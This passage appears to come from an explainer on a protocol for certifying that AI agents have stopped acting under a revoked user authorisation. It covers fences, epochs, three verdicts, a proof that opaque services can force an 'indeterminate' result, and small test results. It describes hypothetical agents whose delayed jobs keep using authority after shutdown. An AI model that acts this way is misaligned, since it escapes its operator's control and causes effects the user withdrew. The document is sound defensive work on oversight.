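The protocol compares the identity of each message, not just the totals. Otherwise, one missing message and one unexpected message could cancel each other out.

This accounting comes from research on *termination detection*, or how to tell when a computation spread over several machines has finished. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published an algorithm for it in 1980. As Zhu and Wang explain, the computation has finished only when every process is idle and no message is in transit. The second condition is needed because two companies could both truthfully report having nothing left to do while a message is still travelling between them.

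Ending someone's authority is a different problem, though. V might still be working for Bob after the user's contract job has ended, and that needn't delay the shutdown. But every agent might be idle while a job that can use the user's authority is scheduled for Monday. The protocol therefore checks for anything that can still use that authority, whether or not a program is running.

### Three possible verdicts

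The protocol ends with one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and the reports account for all the old work | The mail service has a receipt for the first email and refused the second |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows work that could still cause an effect | The weekly update is still active under epoch 4 |
| Indeterminate | The evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | A translation agent at another company hasn't replied |

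If the weekly update is still active and the translation agent hasn't replied, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the active update alone is enough to rule out quiescence. Only a "quiescent" verdict produces a certificate. Santos-Grueiro's definition of quiescence is narrower than Zhu and Wang's. It concerns one authorisation and requires that no work under it can still cause an effect. Zhu and Wang's definition covers one root across many services, and shared work may continue under another root.

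Sometimes "indeterminate" is the best anyone can do. Zhu and Wang prove this for a service that reveals neither a complete list of its remaining work nor enforces a fence. Suppose the translation agent is such a service, and consider two possibilities:

- It has finished, and nothing is left.
- It has a delayed job that will use the user's authority tomorrow.

The operator sees the same evidence whether all work has finished or a delayed job remains, so any method based on that evidence must give the same answer in both cases. If the method is randomised, it must give each answer with the same probability in both. However long she waits, a method that can return "quiescent" can be wrong when a delayed job remains, and one that never returns it cannot detect that the work has finished.

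The proof doesn't rule out getting better evidence. The other company could add a fence or give her a way to check the final state of the work. A dependable end date could also help, but only if it covers everything the agent might have created with the user's authority.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested a version of the protocol on 17 prepared cases, with a central record stored in a file and a separate program as the worker. The most useful comparison uses work that was already scheduled before anyone tried to stop it:

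| What the operator did | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Only cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the epoch without setting a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the epoch and set a fence | 0 of 2 |

The comparison shows that the fence was needed to stop work that already had permission, because retiring the epoch only blocked new grants. The system also refused late effects after a restart and when another program had loaded the record before the shutdown. In another case, it moved work to an independent user's current grant and let it continue.

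All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. Of the 11 that produced a verdict, six were quiescent, three were not quiescent and two were indeterminate. A separately written checker reached the same result in every case. It also rejected 44 corrupted histories, such as one that placed a message after the shutdown instead of before it. Zhu and Wang had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering, so the checker could detect each inconsistency only from the events themselves.

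These results show that the program follows its rules in the cases its designers thought of. They aren't evidence that the protocol would work with real services, because no live provider took part and the "effects" were harmless entries in a local record. MCP and A2A appear in some cases, but only as labels. The proofs apply more widely than the tests, but they assume that every service reports honestly and that the list of services and messages is complete.

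### When no certificate arrives

A single opaque service can keep a certificate from ever being issued, even if every other service has stopped. This could happen often with A2A, which hides an agent's internal workings. An operator who refuses to close a job without a certificate may leave jobs open for years, though Zhu and Wang let her escalate or isolate the unresolved work.

The list of services can also have gaps, like any other record. If nobody lists the service that runs the weekly update, the final check won't show that its report is missing. A fence at the mail service could still stop the update, but only if the mail service requires every request to show which grant it relies on.

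Most jobs probably don't need the full protocol. If an agent only reads public files, revoking its token and waiting for it to expire should be enough. For payments and confidential documents, a fence at the service that makes the payment or sends the mail is worth having even if nobody ever issues a certificate. The operator can also limit what an opaque agent is able to do. If the translation agent returns a draft that only her own gateway can mail, the agent may keep working after the shutdown, but it can't send anything to the client through that gateway once she has set its fence.

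A certificate wouldn't undo anything either. If the first email contained a mistake, the user would have to authorise a correction as a new job with a new grant.
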